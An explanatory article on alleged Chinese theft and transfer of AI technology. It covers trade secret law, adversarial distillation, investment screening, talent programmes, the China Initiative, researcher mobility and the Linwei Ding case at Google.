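# Chinese intellectual property theft and the transfer of AI technology

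## What can be taken, and what counts as theft

Intellectual property theft means taking someone else's inventions, designs or confidential know-how without permission. For decades, US prosecutors and companies have accused Chinese companies, individuals and state services of it in industries as different as aerospace and paint pigment, and more recently in artificial intelligence (AI). Technology transfer is a broader term that covers any movement of technical knowledge from one organisation or country to another, lawful or not.

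In AI, the companies with the most to lose are frontier developers such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train models that are among the most capable available. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that US export controls on advanced chips have left Chinese developers short of compute, the computing power needed to train and run models. According to the paper, they make up for this by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, by industrial espionage, and by training their own models on the answers of American ones. Much of the public evidence for the last claim comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the companies they accuse.

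### What a frontier developer owns

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the most complete thing a thief can take. The model card of *Kimi K3*, a model whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot has published, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte to two bytes per parameter, depending on the format, the weights take up 1.4 to 5.6 terabytes, which fits on one large disk drive. Anyone who has the file can run and adapt the model without doing the research behind it, but they still need a server's worth of AI chips to run one copy and many more to serve the public.

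Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training or running models that save compute or add capability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, describes some that fit into a few sentences of conversation and others that run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Size is a poor guide to value. The attention mechanism behind today's language models, for example, is a compact idea. The study cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Much of that progress appeared in open papers, so the figure overstates what any one company's secrets would bring. To use a stolen method, the taker needs compute, data and engineers who can make it work. The taker can then apply it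 to successive generations of models, whereas stolen weights become outdated.

Training data is the text, code and images from which a model learns. Anyone can collect much of the raw material from the public internet. A rival would want the data that a developer has bought or made, such as expert solutions to hard problems. Such a collection can be small. The research group Epoch AI, which CNAS cites, estimated that the worked examples behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, came to 6.4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 gigabytes of plain text. To benefit from the data, a rival would also need compute and a base model good enough to learn from the examples.

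Designs for chips and computing clusters can be stolen as documents. In January 2026 a jury found that Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had stolen such designs. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the more than two thousand pages he took covered the architecture of Google's own AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. A chip design is of little use without a factory that can make the chip, but parts of the cluster software may help anyone who already owns a large number of chips.

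The last thing a rival can take is the model's answers, which the developer sells to customers. A rival can use them for distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Anthropic alleges that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated the volume at 150 to 400 billion tokens. One company's third of this would be 8 to 21 times the size of the DeepSeek-R1 set, which is closer to one order of magnitude than to the "orders of magnitude" that CNAS claims. To distill a model, the rival needs accounts to query it, a base model of its own and the compute to train that base model.

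### Trade secrets

American law protects most of these assets, if at all, as trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any technical or business information can qualify if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means.

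Courts have not demanded perfection on the first point. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), a guide to the statute, lists confidentiality agreements, locked rooms and need-to-know access among the measures that judges have accepted. In a case about tyre-making machines, an appeals court held that a company need not hide the machines from the employees and suppliers who work on them. This matters for AI developers because many of their methods are useless unless a large engineering staff knows them.

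The requirement that information actually be secret is harder to meet in AI because the field publishes and imitates so quickly. Model weights that anyone may download are no longer secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer some methods from a product's behaviour, though a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are both lawful, so a rival who studies a new model and works out how its maker built it has not committed theft.

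In a civil suit under federal law, the owner has to prove this part of the case. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described a theft of thousands of confidential files but still ordered a new trial. The trial judge had wrongly put the burden of proof on the defendant, according to a law firm's note (Farella Braun + Martel's *Protecting Verdict From Streamlined Case*).

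The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, excludes the skills and talents that an employee develops at work from the definition of a trade secret. Particular facts learned there can still be trade secrets, even if the employee takes them only in memory. A novel compilation of public facts can also be a trade secret, so a well-chosen training set might qualify even if every document in it is on the internet.

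### Two federal crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, set out in the U.S. Code's *§ 1831. Economic espionage* and in § 1832. Both cover stealing a trade secret, copying or sending one without authority, and buying or receiving one while knowing it was stolen. They differ mainly in the mental state they require of the offender.

Section 1832 covers ordinary commercial theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of anyone other than its owner, including the defendant, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison.

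Economic espionage under section 1831 carries up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million, compared with $250,000 for an individual under section 1832. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or its agent. The Congressional Research Service notes that, unlike section 1832, section 1831 requires neither an intent to injure the owner nor a link to commerce, and that the benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as economic.

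A foreign company counts as a "foreign instrumentality" only if a government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. A theft for a private start-up in Shanghai therefore falls under section 1832 unless prosecutors can show a further link to a foreign government. In Ding's case, the judge let seven convictions for theft of trade secrets stand but threw out seven for economic espionage, for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

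Attempt and conspiracy carry the same penalties as the completed crime, and a defendant can be convicted of either even if the information was not a trade secret, as long as they believed it was. Prosecutors can charge conduct outside the United States only if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed an act on US soil to further the crime.

### From lawful transfer to crime

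Most ways of learning from a competitor are legal. A company may read its papers, license its technology, download its open-weight models, whose weights are public, and hire its staff. Of these, hiring most easily becomes unlawful. The new employer may use all the recruit's skills, including tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot get from documents. But persuading the recruit to bring the old employer's files is inducement to breach a duty of secrecy, which the statute lists among improper means.

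Theft is harder to prosecute when a person has only memorised the secret. The Justice Department has argued that memorising a secret and then exploiting it can be a crime, but its manual, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, recommends using tangible evidence of copying wherever it exists. Without such evidence, a defendant can claim to have had the same idea independently. Where the facts are unclear, the manual suggests that the company sue first and return to prosecutors if it finds more evidence.

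Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and OpenAI sells customers tools for doing it. US officials and analysts call distillation adversarial when a developer trains a model on another model's answers and gets them through access that the other model's owner has forbidden, for instance by using false account details or connecting from a country the owner does not serve. This breaches the contract for using the service, but lawyers disagree about whether it is also theft.

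Misappropriating a trade secret is a more serious wrong, and owners have been able to sue over it in federal court since 2016. Much of the same conduct is also a crime under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. Breaking into a computer to get the secret is also an offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and prosecutors can often charge wire fraud too.

### How far a state is involved

Whether someone committed a crime and whether a government was involved are separate questions, and the second has at least four possible answers.

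A theft is directed if an official tells someone what to take. Investigators found letters from a Chinese intelligence service with such instructions at the home of Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer who was sentenced to 16 years in prison in 2010.

The state encourages theft if officials make known what they want, or reward whoever supplies it, without ordering a theft. Quimbee's *United States v. Liew*, a summary for law students, describes a meeting in the early 1990s at which a high-ranking Chinese official told Walter Liew that one method of making the pigment titanium dioxide was a government priority. Liew then solicited DuPont employees for the company's version of that method. A jury convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the outcome only in part in *United States v. Liew*. In the Ding indictment, the Justice Department makes a similar but broader allegation that state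 talent programmes offer researchers abroad salaries, research funds and laboratory space in exchange for bringing their knowledge to China.

State officials may also learn that a technology was stolen and accept it without having requested the theft. This kind of involvement is probably the hardest to document, because officials who only acquiesce leave few records. A theft may also involve no state at all. In the Ninth Circuit case *United States v. Donald Olgado*, the defendant had downloaded several thousand files from the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, and prosecutors alleged that the files were for a spin-off company.

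Evidence of one degree of state involvement is weak evidence of another. A published industrial plan shows what a government wants, but thousands of engineers read such plans and steal nothing. State ownership shows who controls a company, but not who ordered a particular act. US prosecutors charged the state-owned Pangang Group with economic espionage but permanently dropped the case in July 2026, after 15 years, so the charges remain allegations (Sidley, *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, 2026).

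A verdict under section 1831 does not establish how far the government was involved either, because the offence depends on what the thief intended or knew, not on what the government did. Judge Vince Chhabria, who tried the Ding case, ruled in 2025 that the section does not require a government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft (Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025)). The ruling is in some tension with the commentary in the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, which advises judges to use that jury instruction where there is evidence of intelligence activity that a government sponsored or coordinated. Chhabria also distinguished benefiting China's government from benefiting China as a country or enriching the defendant. On this reading, someone could commit economic espionage for a government that never asked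 for the theft, but a person who stole for a Chinese company in the hope of getting rich from state contracts might not be guilty of it.

An acquittal shows only that the proof fell short of the criminal standard. Still, although an FBI official said after the January verdict that Ding had stolen "on behalf of China's government", by August the judge had found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

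### The methods compared

Some methods are easier for owners to detect than others. Comet quickly found out that its files were gone. A conversation leaves no log, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated obtaining algorithmic secrets through people as highly feasible for attackers of every skill level. When someone distills a model through the developer's own service, the developer can see the questions, accounts and traffic patterns, but it may see little when the model runs on another company's cloud. The table's detection entries are estimates based on this kind of evidence, and its last column refers to US law.

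| Method | What the taker gets | Access needed | Is the owner likely to notice? | Plainly illegal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading papers, downloading open-weight models | Published methods and weights | An internet connection | Nothing to notice | No |
| Licensing or investment | Whatever the agreement covers, sometimes know-how beyond it | A deal with the owner | Yes, as a party to the deal | No, within the terms and investment rules |
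| Hiring | Skills and tacit knowledge | A job offer | Sees the departure, not what the person remembers | No, unless the recruit brings trade secrets |
| Conversation with staff | Algorithmic secrets that are short enough to tell | Contact with someone who knows them | Rarely | Often a breach of confidence; a crime is hard to prove |
| Copying by an insider | Documents, code, chip and cluster designs, data | A work account | Sometimes, if anyone checks the logs | Yes, if the files hold trade secrets |
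| Network intrusion | Anything on the machines reached | A stolen password or a software flaw | Uncertain, and often late | Yes |
| Theft of weights | A complete working model | The servers that hold the weights, and a way to move terabytes | More likely than with a small secret, because of the volume | Yes, if the weights are secret |
| Adversarial distillation | Answers, and through them some of the model's abilities | Customer accounts, often through a reseller | Often on its own service, less so elsewhere | Breaks the terms of service; whether it is theft is disputed |

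## Transfer through investment, recruitment and open research

### Market access in exchange for know-how

For many years, Chinese law allowed foreign companies into certain industries only through joint ventures, which they own together with a Chinese partner. A joint venture cannot make anything without the foreign partner's designs and production methods, and the Chinese partner's engineers learn these on the job. Engineers who later move to the partner's own factory can take the tacit knowledge they gained with them without copying any files.

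Official approvals can have a similar effect. A company may need several permits to build a plant or sell a product in China, and to get them it may have to describe its process to officials and their expert advisers. An official who wants a local firm to have the technology can also hint at this and delay the permit, and the company will struggle to prove the reason for the delay.

In March 2018 the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) reported on these practices under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets it respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs. It found that the Chinese government had used joint venture requirements, limits on foreign ownership, reviews and licences to require or pressure American companies to transfer technology. It also found that Chinese licensing rules forced American technology owners to accept terms that favoured the Chinese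 side. USTR's *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation* (2024) restates the other two findings, that the government had directed and unfairly helped Chinese companies to buy American ones for their technology, and that it had carried out or supported break-ins to company networks. USTR estimated the harm at $50 billion or more a year, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Section 301 Investigation Update*. The estimate covers all four practices together, with no separate figure for joint ventures.

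The Chinese government denies that it forces foreign companies to transfer technology. *The facts and China's position on China-US trade friction* (2018), a government white paper published by the state newspaper China Daily, argues that foreign companies signed these contracts voluntarily, to reach a growing market and cut their costs. According to the paper, multinationals transfer obsolete or standardised technology so that they can earn fees from it for some years longer, and they invest the money in the next generation. A 2019 white paper, reproduced by the USC U.S.-China Institute, called the charges of theft and forced transfer "utterly unfounded".

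Both accounts can be true of the same contract. *The Shapeshifting Evolution of Chinese Technology Acquisition*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank critical of the Chinese government, also describes foreign businesses as willing to trade technology for a chance at the market. A transfer the owner agreed to is very hard to call theft. But a company that may enter only with a partner has less bargaining power than one that may enter alone, and if it refuses the terms, a competitor may accept them. The American complaint is about who set those terms, which is a matter for trade law.

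In March 2019, during the tariff dispute that followed, China's legislature passed a new foreign investment law, which took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 22 forbids officials to force any transfer of technology "by administrative means" (*Foreign Investment Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2019, English text from Shenzhen Government Online). Under other articles, officials must keep foreign companies' trade secrets confidential and can face criminal liability if they leak any. According to a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, *The US-China Trade War and Liberalisation of China's Technology Transfer Rules* (2019), the government also revoked the parts of its technology-import regulations that conflicted with Article 22.

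The ban applies to officials, so a joint venture partner can still ask for the technology. The government can also still require a company to have a partner. *China in the WTO*, a 2021 paper from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, reports that companies still felt compelled to hand over technology, and argues that nothing will change until governments treat the problem as one of market access. In a 2024 review, USTR credited the Chinese government with dropping joint venture requirements in some sectors, but called its measures superficial and said that the pressure continued. The agency has a stake in that judgement, since the same review recommended keeping its tariffs and raising some of them.

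Surveys suggest that companies have become less worried about forced technology transfer, though they are an imperfect guide. In early 2019, one in five European companies in China said they felt compelled to hand over technology for market access, twice the share of two years before, according to the Associated Press' *More companies in China handing over technology* (2019). *Member Survey 2026* (Sullivan, 2026), based on 175 responses from members of the US-China Business Council, a trade association, does not list forced transfer among their ten greatest challenges. Intellectual property protection ranks seventh, its highest place since 2021, and trade secrets have overtaken patents as the main concern. The two surveys covered different companies and used different questions, and surveys of companies that do business in China miss any that left over this issue.

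Sullivan also found that 37 percent of the companies that answered use research done in China for their global products. This research involves sharing data and methods with local partners, regardless of what the law says about forced transfer.

This bargain barely applies to frontier AI, because Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China and Chinese officials therefore have no market access to withhold from them. Cloud companies are more exposed. Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services in China through local operators, which learn something about running large data centres but do not receive a frontier model this way. Makers of chips, robots and cars have more to lose, because they have customers or factories in China.

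### Acquisitions and minority stakes

The buyer of a whole company gets its patents and documents, and usually the staff who understand them. A minority investor gets less, but one with a board seat or a right to see technical plans can still learn a good deal about a start-up's methods for a modest sum.

*China's Foreign Technology Wish List* (Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi, 2021) describes science and technology diplomats at Chinese embassies and consulates in 52 countries, whose work includes following local breakthroughs and identifying investment opportunities for Chinese firms. This supports USTR's finding that the state encourages acquisitions, but it does not show that an official ordered any particular one. Many buyers had ordinary commercial reasons.

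The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security, and the president can block a deal that poses such a risk. Until 2018, CFIUS could in most cases act only if the buyer would gain control of the American company. That year, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act extended its authority to smaller stakes in companies with critical technology if the investor would get a board seat, non-public technical information or a say in technical decisions. Since January 2025, the Treasury has also restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced AI, chips and quantum technology, on the grounds that investors bring advice and contacts as well as money.

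Chinese investment in American companies fell steeply after 2016. Screening explains only part of the decline, because the Chinese government was also restricting capital outflows at the time. Critics also doubt that reviewing cases one at a time can counter a broader strategy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Reassessing Threats to US Innovation Posed by China and Implications* (2022) calls investment screening, export controls and similar tools "whack-a-mole efforts" and says limited resources leave agencies little ability to see how the cases connect. For example, a company that cannot buy a start-up can still try to hire its engineers.

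Leading AI developers can easily raise money from other investors, and a Chinese stake in one of them would attract immediate scrutiny. Chinese investment is probably a more important route for technology transfer from small suppliers, such as companies that design chips or prepare training data, which need money and attract less attention.

### Talent programmes

China's central government launched its best-known recruitment scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, in 2008, and local governments run their own, as the Japanese research institute RIETI describes. These schemes are meant to bring scientists, engineers and founders to China, including many who left to study abroad.

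A candidate usually applies with a host, such as a university, a company or a local science park. The application describes the candidate's record and a plan for research or a business, and a panel of experts judges it. A successful candidate signs a contract with the host that may specify how much time the recruit will spend in China and who will own the results. Some posts are full-time, while others let the recruit keep a job abroad. Linwei Ding, for instance, applied to a Shanghai programme while still working for Google.

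The rewards for recruits can be large. According to US prosecutors, Wuhan University of Technology's contract with the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber provided up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. A jury convicted Lieber in 2021 of lying to federal officials about his involvement and of tax offences. Prosecutors did not accuse him of passing on secrets.

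Taking part in a foreign talent programme is lawful for most people. Many governments pay to attract scientists, and anyone may accept a better post abroad. Legal trouble usually starts with concealment. A researcher who hides a second salary from a funding agency or the tax office commits an offence, even if every result is published. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 went further and barred anyone working on a federal research grant from "malign" programmes. These are schemes tied to China or another country of concern that reward recruits for such things as transferring intellectual property without authority, keeping the appointment secret or recruiting colleagues. The rule does not cover an engineer at a private AI company who has no federal grant, but the engineer's employment contract and trade secret law still apply.

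The recruitment programmes create a risk of theft because their panels favour applicants who offer something China lacks, and an engineer's most marketable knowledge often belongs to a current employer. Part-time appointments increase the risk, since two employers may then have a claim on the same work. Tromblay (2025), in a paper for the technology-policy think tank ITIF, asserts that Thousand Talents and newer "foreign expert" schemes have turned staff of American firms into conduits for trade secrets.

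It is unclear how often this happens. Of the 77 known cases in the China Initiative, a federal crackdown on Chinese espionage, 19 involved scientists suspected of joining Thousand Talents. Prosecutors accused 14 of the 19 of failing to disclose Chinese affiliations, but did not accuse any of those 14 of transferring intellectual property to China. These cases are better evidence about universities than about companies, though, because academics publish most of what they know, unlike engineers in industry.

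The programmes' money probably matters less in AI than it once did. Leading developers pay senior researchers well above what Lieber's contract offered, and Chinese AI companies can make competitive offers without a state scheme. The programmes may appeal more to someone who wants to found a company and needs an official backer, laboratory space and introductions.

### The China Initiative

Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced the China Initiative in November 2018 so that the Justice Department would more aggressively pursue trade secret theft and economic espionage committed for China's benefit. The initiative soon extended to university researchers.

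The exact number of China Initiative cases is unknown because the Justice Department never defined what counted as one and changed the list on its website. MIT Technology Review counted 77. Bloomberg News analysed 50 indictments that the department listed in December 2021. The largest group, 38 percent, accused academics of fraud for hiding ties to Chinese institutions. About a fifth concerned sanctions or illegal exports, and another fifth concerned economic espionage. Only three of the 50 alleged that someone had passed secrets to Chinese agents.

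Several of the cases against academics failed. Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, faced charges of hiding a Chinese affiliation from NASA, which funded his research. FBI agents had watched Hu for 21 months without finding evidence of espionage, and at trial one of them admitted giving false information about him. The jury could not reach a verdict in June 2021, and in September the judge acquitted Hu, ruling that no rational jury could find that he had schemed to defraud NASA. The university, which had dismissed Hu, reinstated him in 2022.

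Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, of concealing Chinese contracts, appointments and awards from the Department of Energy. MIT's president replied that the contract at issue was MIT's own agreement with a university in Shenzhen, which would give MIT $25 million over five years. Prosecutors later recommended dropping the charges, and the court dismissed them in January 2022.

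Critics argued that the campaign damaged the research it was supposed to protect. In June 2021, Emily Weinstein of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and her co-author Ainikki Riikonen called it counterproductive for American innovation. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identify as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. It also cites studies that found a sharp rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists leaving the United States.

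The initiative was only one possible cause. Visa restrictions began in the same year, the pandemic cut off travel, and good research jobs in China multiplied. Dissatisfaction later spread well beyond one group. RIETI cites a March 2025 Nature survey in which about 75 percent of more than 1,600 researchers in the United States said they were considering leaving because of the Trump administration's policies. The prosecutions probably pushed some scientists out, but the evidence does not show how many would otherwise have stayed.

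Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who ended the initiative in February 2022, acknowledged a perception that it treated people of Chinese origin as disloyal, but he defended the pending cases and said the department would keep countering the Chinese government by other means. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, said there were many disclosure cases because espionage takes time to investigate. That is a fair explanation of the mix of cases, since a count taken after three years will miss slow investigations, but it does not explain why prosecutors charged Hu and Chen. Republicans in the House of Representatives later tried to revive the programme, but lawmakers dropped the latest proposal in January 2026.

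### Where AI researchers train and work

A country that treats researchers from China mainly as a security risk has to weigh that risk against how much of its AI research they do. A Paulson Institute study, cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, found that 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

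Most Chinese AI researchers who come to the United States appear to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang looked at 100 researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities who, in 2019, worked or studied at American institutions and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere. Graduates who return and start companies bring years of tacit knowledge to them. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023.

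The larger change is among researchers who never leave China. Researchers with first degrees from China made up 29 percent of the authors sampled from NeurIPS 2019 and nearly half in 2022. Over the same period, the share of authors working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share at American ones fell from 59 to 42 percent. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites figures from The Economist showing that half of the researchers presenting in 2025 began their careers in China. This suggests that most of the rise had happened by 2022.

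Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers, the latest of which covers its V4 model of April 2026. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among the core group of 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only 10 had done so. Another 80 authors had held an American affiliation at some point. They were the most cited in the pool, and most of them now work in China.

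That last finding is compatible with the 87 who stayed, because the two studies selected people differently. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in the United States and followed them over time. The Hoover Institution study started with people who had written papers for a Chinese company and traced their earlier careers, so it was bound to find many who had returned. It cannot show how likely an American-trained researcher is to leave, but it does show that recruitment from abroad helped DeepSeek and that most of its authors with known careers had trained and worked in China.

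The movement of people is probably the most important channel for transferring AI technology today without a break-in, and most of it is legal. If a government tried to stop it by making researchers from China unwelcome, it would mainly lose people who, on the evidence so far, tend to stay in the country.

### Published research and open-weight models

Reading published research is the cheapest way to acquire foreign technology, and the Chinese state has organised this work for longer than most states. In a study for CSET, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang describe a system that rests on statutes dating back to 1958 and that helped China to develop nuclear weapons. They estimate that it employs some 100,000 people, who collect and analyse foreign science from open sources or work in the field. The system is centrally directed but operates through separate organisations at every level of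 government. Its staff are specialists in the relevant disciplines, measure their own output and work closely with the "customers" who use it. The profession has more than a dozen journals.

The two authors add that Chinese officials do not separate "intelligence" from "information" as American ones do, since the word *qingbao* covers both. American agencies use open sources mainly to support secret reporting, whereas Chinese agencies turn to open sources first. In CSET's *The US Could Learn Something From China's Spy Tactics*, Hannas calls this open-source collection "arguably the most benign aspect" of China's effort to gather the world's science. The authors recommend that the United States build a similar centre.

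The figure of 100,000 covers all of science and technology, and it includes people who do no covert work and only read journals. Such an organisation may add little in AI, because the papers are in English and free online, often with the code, and an engineer at DeepSeek can read a new one the day it appears. A collection service is more useful for gathering material that is public but scattered, such as patents, theses and job advertisements, or for advising officials on which foreign results deserve funding.

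Published papers have been a major channel for transferring AI methods, but American frontier developers now keep more of their methods secret. Rivals can therefore learn less from the open literature about what these companies are doing, and have more reason to hire the developers' staff or steal their files.

Knowledge also flows out of China. DeepSeek has described its main models in papers that anyone can read, and a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at NeurIPS in 2025, as KrASIA reports. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, many American start-ups now build their products on Kimi, Qwen and other Chinese open-weight models, often because these perform well at a lower cost than closed American models. Sheehan and Zhuang do not say how many start-ups do this, so the scale of this flow is uncertain.

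## Theft by insiders at AI companies

As frontier developers publish less of their research, more of what rivals want is available only to the developers' employees. An engineer at the company already has a valid account, knows which of its millions of files are valuable and has the tacit knowledge to use them, whereas an intruder must first break into the network and then work out which files matter. Engineers also copy documents as part of their job, so theft can look like ordinary work.

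Foreign intelligence services recruit some insiders as agents, pay them and can ask them for particular information. These agents have no reason to resign and may stay in their jobs for years. In August 2025 a jury convicted Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, of espionage. Prosecutors had accused him of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*.

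Other insiders steal for themselves. Some take files to help them start a company, but they also have to describe their technology to investors, which makes them easier to notice. Others take files that may help them in a new job at a competitor. Anthony Levandowski, who worked on Google's self-driving cars and later became an Uber executive, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret from Google and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*.

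These motives can mix. A founder who starts with private ambitions may later look for state customers, and half of the case against Linwei Ding depended on when he began doing so.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres. His main task was to improve the efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the AI chips that Google buys from outside suppliers. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the data centres' hardware and software.

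In August 2020 Ding began talking to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies over the next year and a half, according to an account of the trial in The Wire China, a news magazine. One company thought he had too little experience in GPU research. Another worried that someone used to Google's in-house systems might not adapt to a different company's.

In May 2022 Ding had a video call with Yuan Ye, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security start-up looking for a chief technology officer. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 documents from his work laptop to a personal account. He uploaded more in June and July, bringing the total to nearly 600. In June, Rongshu offered him the job for 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and company stock, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

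That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's engineers about Google's internal document library. Ding preferred to wait until he was in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. American law makes roughly the same distinction, except that it still protects specific secrets a former employee remembers. Ding, however, still worked at Google and had already copied hundreds of documents.

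He continued to upload files until 2 May 2023. Google's monitoring software missed them partly because he pasted text and screenshots into his own notes and uploaded those instead of the original documents. A member of Google's security team testified that this removed the author names and folder details that the software used to recognise confidential material.

Published counts of the files differ, mostly because they come from different stages of the case. The Indian newspaper Mint gives more than 500, a figure that probably comes from the first indictment, in March 2024. The superseding indictment of February 2025 raised the count to more than 1,000. By the end of the trial, prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They charged only 105 of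 these documents, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets.

### Rongshu and Zhisuan

Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022, and in December he began joining Rongshu's meetings with investors. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, and Yuan and Ding decided to build a supercomputer that could train large language models. They set out to raise $5 million to $8 million.

In April 2023 they pitched the project to several well-known Chinese investment firms, all of which declined. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, thought the pitch omitted too many technical points. Ding had copied almost all the files in the case by then, so the omissions fit his lawyers' claim that he was not using the files. This is weak evidence, though, because founders also withhold technical details from investors to protect their technology.

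Ding left Rongshu late that month and pursued the idea on his own under the name Zhisuan ("smart computing"). On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that invests $300,000 in each start-up it accepts, in return for a 7 percent stake. According to prosecutors, he listed a Google vice-president as a reference and set up a fake email account in that person's name. When MiraclePlus asked for a phone call, he installed a voice-changing program on his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him.

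Ding's known dealings with Chinese state bodies date from that autumn. In early November 2023 he met with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and reported that it was willing to invest 10 million yuan alongside other investors. The next day he visited a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan and a university in Sichuan also agreed to apply jointly for state research projects. When Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing on 24 November, he listed Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers, among its prospective customers. A company document from the same month mentioned the team's experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

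In December Ding applied to a talent programme run by a district of Shanghai, promising to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. The Department of Justice used the application as evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, though a founder who wanted cheap office space and a subsidy would have written the same thing.

### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded another 66 files, and Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about employees, and the company suspected that he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. On 8 December an investigator questioned him by video. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted all the company information he had. The investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

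Google also failed to flag that Ding's badge and network connection were in different places, although the indictment describes a system that raises an alert for such mismatches. An intern had been scanning Ding's badge at the office so that he would appear to be there.

Ding resigned on 26 December. A few days later someone outside the company told Google about his presentation in Beijing. Google cut off his network access within about an hour, and its investigators then found the 2022 and 2023 uploads in his activity history. Ding went to the office the next morning and deleted thousands of the exported files from his laptop before Google locked it. On 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing, FBI agents searched his home.

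Without the tip, he would probably have left the country before anyone looked at the logs. Nineteen months had passed since the first upload.

### What the files held

The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three concern Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). They cover the chip's inner workings, the design of the machines built around it, and the software that manages them. Two cover Google's GPU machines and the software that links and allocates them. The last two concern the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines, and its software.

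None of the seven categories covers model weights, training data or methods for training a model. Someone with all 105 documents could not have run Gemini, Google's language model, but would have known a good deal about how Google builds and operates the computers that train it.

Prosecutors argued that the documents let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process", according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also called an MIT computer science professor to try to show that the technology was extremely valuable. But a defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the documents.

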